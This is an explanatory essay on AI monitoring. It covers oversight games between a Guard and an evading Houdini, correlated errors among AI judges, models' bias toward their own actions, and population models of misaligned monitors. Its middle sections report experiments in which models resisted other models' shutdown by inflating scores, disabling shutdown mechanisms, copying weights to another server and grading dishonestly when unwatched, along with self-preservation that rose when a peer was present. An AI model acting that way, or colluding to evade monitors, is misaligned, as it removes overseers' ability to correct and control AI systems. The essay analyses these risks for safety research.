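The study represented oversight with four games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the Guard picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program, which the Guard then inspects. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. The last column of the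 table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points more capable than the Guard.

| Game | Who gains more from extra capability | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is no better than the others, because a judge tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. But a gap of 400 points is so large that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, whereas the leading companies' models are almost level. The results therefore apply more to an old, trusted model watching a much newer one than to rivals watching each other.

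Brin hopes that AI monitors will improve along with the systems they watch. In three of the four games, Guards did gain more from extra capability than Houdinis. Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code because stronger ones were more likely to write a flawed program that passed the ordinary tests, not because they got better at hiding flaws.

All four percentages are extrapolated from lines fitted to the results. The models, which are now old, were told to misbehave, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. A system with its own reasons to deceive might be much better at it.

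Developers could also cross a large gap in steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one until people could trust that one too, and the stronger model would then oversee the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose that the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first monitor, and that each point of capability adds one point of skill in either role. The formula then gives these chances of success:

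| Guard's chance against an equally capable Houdini | One step of 1,000 points | Five steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 91% | 3% | 25% |
| 99% | 24% | 86% |

Small steps help a great deal if the task already favours the monitor, but do harm if it doesn't. Choosing what to monitor and how can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

The danger also returns with each new generation of AI. If each generation brings a 10% chance that people permanently lose control, and a new one arrives every four months, the chance that they have done so passes 50% after about 26 months. If the chance per generation is 1%, that takes about 23 years.

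A weaker system can still teach a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker models that had specialised in the task. On average, the strong models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They improved most where they and their teachers made different mistakes. But the strong models weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker system can catch a stronger one that is trying to deceive it.

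Weaker monitors may also raise false alarms. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, presumably because they mark right answers as wrong when they would have answered differently. They overrate less accurate models, because they accept mistakes they would have made too.

### When monitors miss the same things

Using several monitors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of questions right. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, that is half of the possible agreement beyond chance:

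(0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions. If one checked the other's answers, it would miss 55% of the mistakes instead of 10%. Goel and colleagues use a version of this measure that also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

In one study, nine models without an answer key judged the answers that 39 models gave to more than 8,700 difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them (the average correlation was 0.84). More accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

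Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, people will rely on AI monitors most when the monitors are worst at catching each other's mistakes. However, the study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and didn't establish what causes it.

Newer results point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. With an average correlation ρ, *n* judges provide about as much information as

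*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is 3.5 for these ten. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, so buying monitors from several companies may add less protection than it seems to.

Using a different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models" and found that both types made many of the same errors. Shared training data could explain this, but so could disagreement among the people whose ratings served as the standard.

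*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

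These studies tested monitors on questions of fact and quality, not on catching a system that was trying to deceive them, but the results are still a reason not to assume that several monitors are independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which mistakes the judges share. For a monitor, these could be known cases of misbehaviour.

### When a monitor takes the other side

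A monitor may detect misbehaviour but not report it. The clearest case is a system that monitors itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models on tasks such as approving changes to code. The models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared to be their own. The bias was strongest for actions they had just generated, and much weaker or absent for the work of people and other models. A separate monitor is therefore better than self-monitoring, but it can still favour the system it monitors.

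*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They put seven leading models to work at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Each model had to assess another model or manage the files containing that model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown. It learned about the other model and their past dealings from documents it found while working.

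All seven models protected another model from shutdown at significant rates. Some inflated the other model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Some models graded dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching. Protection was weaker when the two models had worked together badly, but every model still showed some.

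Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Open refusal is still a problem, but people at least know that they need another monitor.

The high rates come from particular scenarios, so they don't measure how often a monitor would do this in ordinary use. The models may have been acting out a story. OpenBrain is also the name of the leading developer in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI can escape human control. The researchers consider role-play a possible explanation, along with imitation of training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real tendency to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that they don't know which explanation is right.

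Google DeepMind had recently found that models seldom schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of achieving their goal. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the test in software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. That makes the result harder to dismiss as an effect of the test setting, although the task was still invented.

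Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, ran a separate experiment in which four models variously overrode the shutdown, refused on principle, or complied fully. Some models also protected themselves more when another model was present. GPT-4o protected itself in 1% of cases without another model and 43% with one, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 2% to 83%. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) relays a newspaper report of another study, from Stuttgart and Oxford, in which agents tried to block a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. This third-hand account is only weak support.

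Some models comply fully, so developers can test for partiality before choosing a monitor. They can also keep a monitor from learning what will happen to the system it assesses, in line with Drexler's advice to limit what each component knows. This works less well with a capable monitor, which could guess the outcome.

### When misaligned systems join the monitors

Monitoring also affects which AI systems become common. Mohseni models a population in which each system grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned systems leave a share *x*_a to people, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned system with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. On average, then, a misaligned system keeps 1 − σ*q*, while an aligned one keeps 1 − *x*_a. Misaligned systems spread if

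σ*q* < *x*_a.

The more generous aligned systems are, the better the monitoring has to be. If monitors take half the resources of any offender they catch (σ = 0.5), they must catch at least 20% of misaligned systems when aligned systems give people 10% of their resources, and at least 60% when aligned systems give 30%.

The monitors themselves may come from the population they watch. If a fraction *z* of the population is misaligned, so is that fraction of the monitors, and Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors report nothing. Detection then falls from its initial value *q*₀ to *q*₀(1 − *z*). This creates a tipping point at

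*z* = 1 − *x*_a/(σ*q*₀).

With *x*_a = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and *q*₀ = 0.4, the tipping point is one half.

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Average loss of a misaligned system | Misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 40% | 20% | Die out |
| 40% | 24% | 12% | Die out |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | Hold steady |
| 60% | 16% | 8% | Spread |
| 90% | 4% | 2% | Spread |

A population can pass the tipping point without misalignment spreading gradually. If 60% of the systems are copies of one model, and a faulty update makes that model misaligned, the misaligned share jumps to 60% at once. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. In the example, outside monitors would keep detecting 40% of misaligned systems, and misaligned systems would die out whatever their initial share. But a monitor from another company may not be independent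 enough.

False alarms, which the formula leaves out, can also reverse the result. Suppose aligned systems give 10% of their resources to people, and monitors wrongly flag a quarter of these systems and take half of what those flagged have left. An aligned system then keeps about 79% of its resources on average, less than the 80% that a misaligned one keeps when detection is at its best. Misaligned systems would therefore spread even if every monitor were honest.

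In Mohseni's model, one well-aligned AI can't make up for others that care too little. Monitors therefore have to watch every system with substantial resources, and keep watching it after it has passed a test.

### A report that nobody acts on

Detection alone doesn't change what a misaligned system stands to lose. If nobody acts on reports, σ is 0 and misaligned systems spread even when monitors detect all of them. DeepMind's whistleblowing agents and the early alert about OpenAI's message boards show that an accurate warning can have no effect.

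People may ignore a monitor's alarms because there are too many. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise nine true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. Staff who can investigate 100 alarms a day would find a true one about every 11 days. Staff who have found nothing for a week may also stop looking carefully.

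A second monitor could check the alarms before the staff do. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would leave about eight true alarms and 100 false ones, which the staff could handle. If it repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain.

Developers could instead let monitors block actions on their own. That would be fast enough, but at the same error rate they would also block 10,000 harmless actions a day, and companies under pressure to keep up with rivals might switch them off. The monitors would also have power over other systems, so a misaligned monitor would be more dangerous.

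### Who checks the last monitor

If a monitor can be mistaken or biased, something has to check it, and the same applies to the checker. The chain could end with people, a system too weak to plot, or a system without goals. AI systems could also check each other in a circle, but this gives little protection if they collude. Whatever enforces a law between people and AI would need checking for the same reason.

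People can check a monitor without repeating all of its work by planting known violations and counting how many it reports. If it reports all 300 violations in a random sample, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of violations like those. But the test covers only the kinds of violation people have thought of, and it doesn't work if the monitor can tell planted violations from real ones.

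People can also re-examine a random sample of the monitor's decisions. If they check 1% of them, a monitor that covers up 100 violations has a 63% chance of being caught, while one that covers up a single violation has a 1% chance. So random checks are likely to catch a monitor that is habitually dishonest, but not one that is honest until a decisive moment. People must also be able to recognise a violation, which will be harder if the system they are examining is far more capable than they are.

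### What imperfect monitors can still do

Defenders of AI monitoring reply that even imperfect monitors can deter misbehaviour if they make getting caught likely enough. Suppose a misaligned AI would gain 100 units from a successful attack and lose 50 if caught. It does better to behave if its chance of being caught is above two thirds. One monitor that catches 40% of attacks isn't enough, and neither are three that always miss the same ones, but three whose errors are independent would together catch 78%. Developers could therefore gain more from making monitors less alike than from making each one slightly better, although the evidence on shared errors suggests that monitors can't be made fully independent.

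Correlated failure can also help the monitors. If a thousand copies of one model each misbehave in a way that has only a 1% chance of being caught, the monitors will almost certainly catch at least one. The developer can then withdraw all the copies, because one copy's behavior is evidence about the rest. This doesn't work against a model whose copies all behave well until they have a good chance of winning, though such a model has to do useful work for people while it waits.

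That delay could be the most valuable thing monitors provide. Drexler would use it to build up the world's defences. Mohseni would use it to develop ways to verify alignment, enforce agreements with AI, and give AI goals that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. Both uses depend on developers not treating each success of their monitors as a reason to build a stronger system sooner. Doing so would widen the gap between the monitors and the systems they watch, and leave less time to solve the problems that monitoring doesn't.
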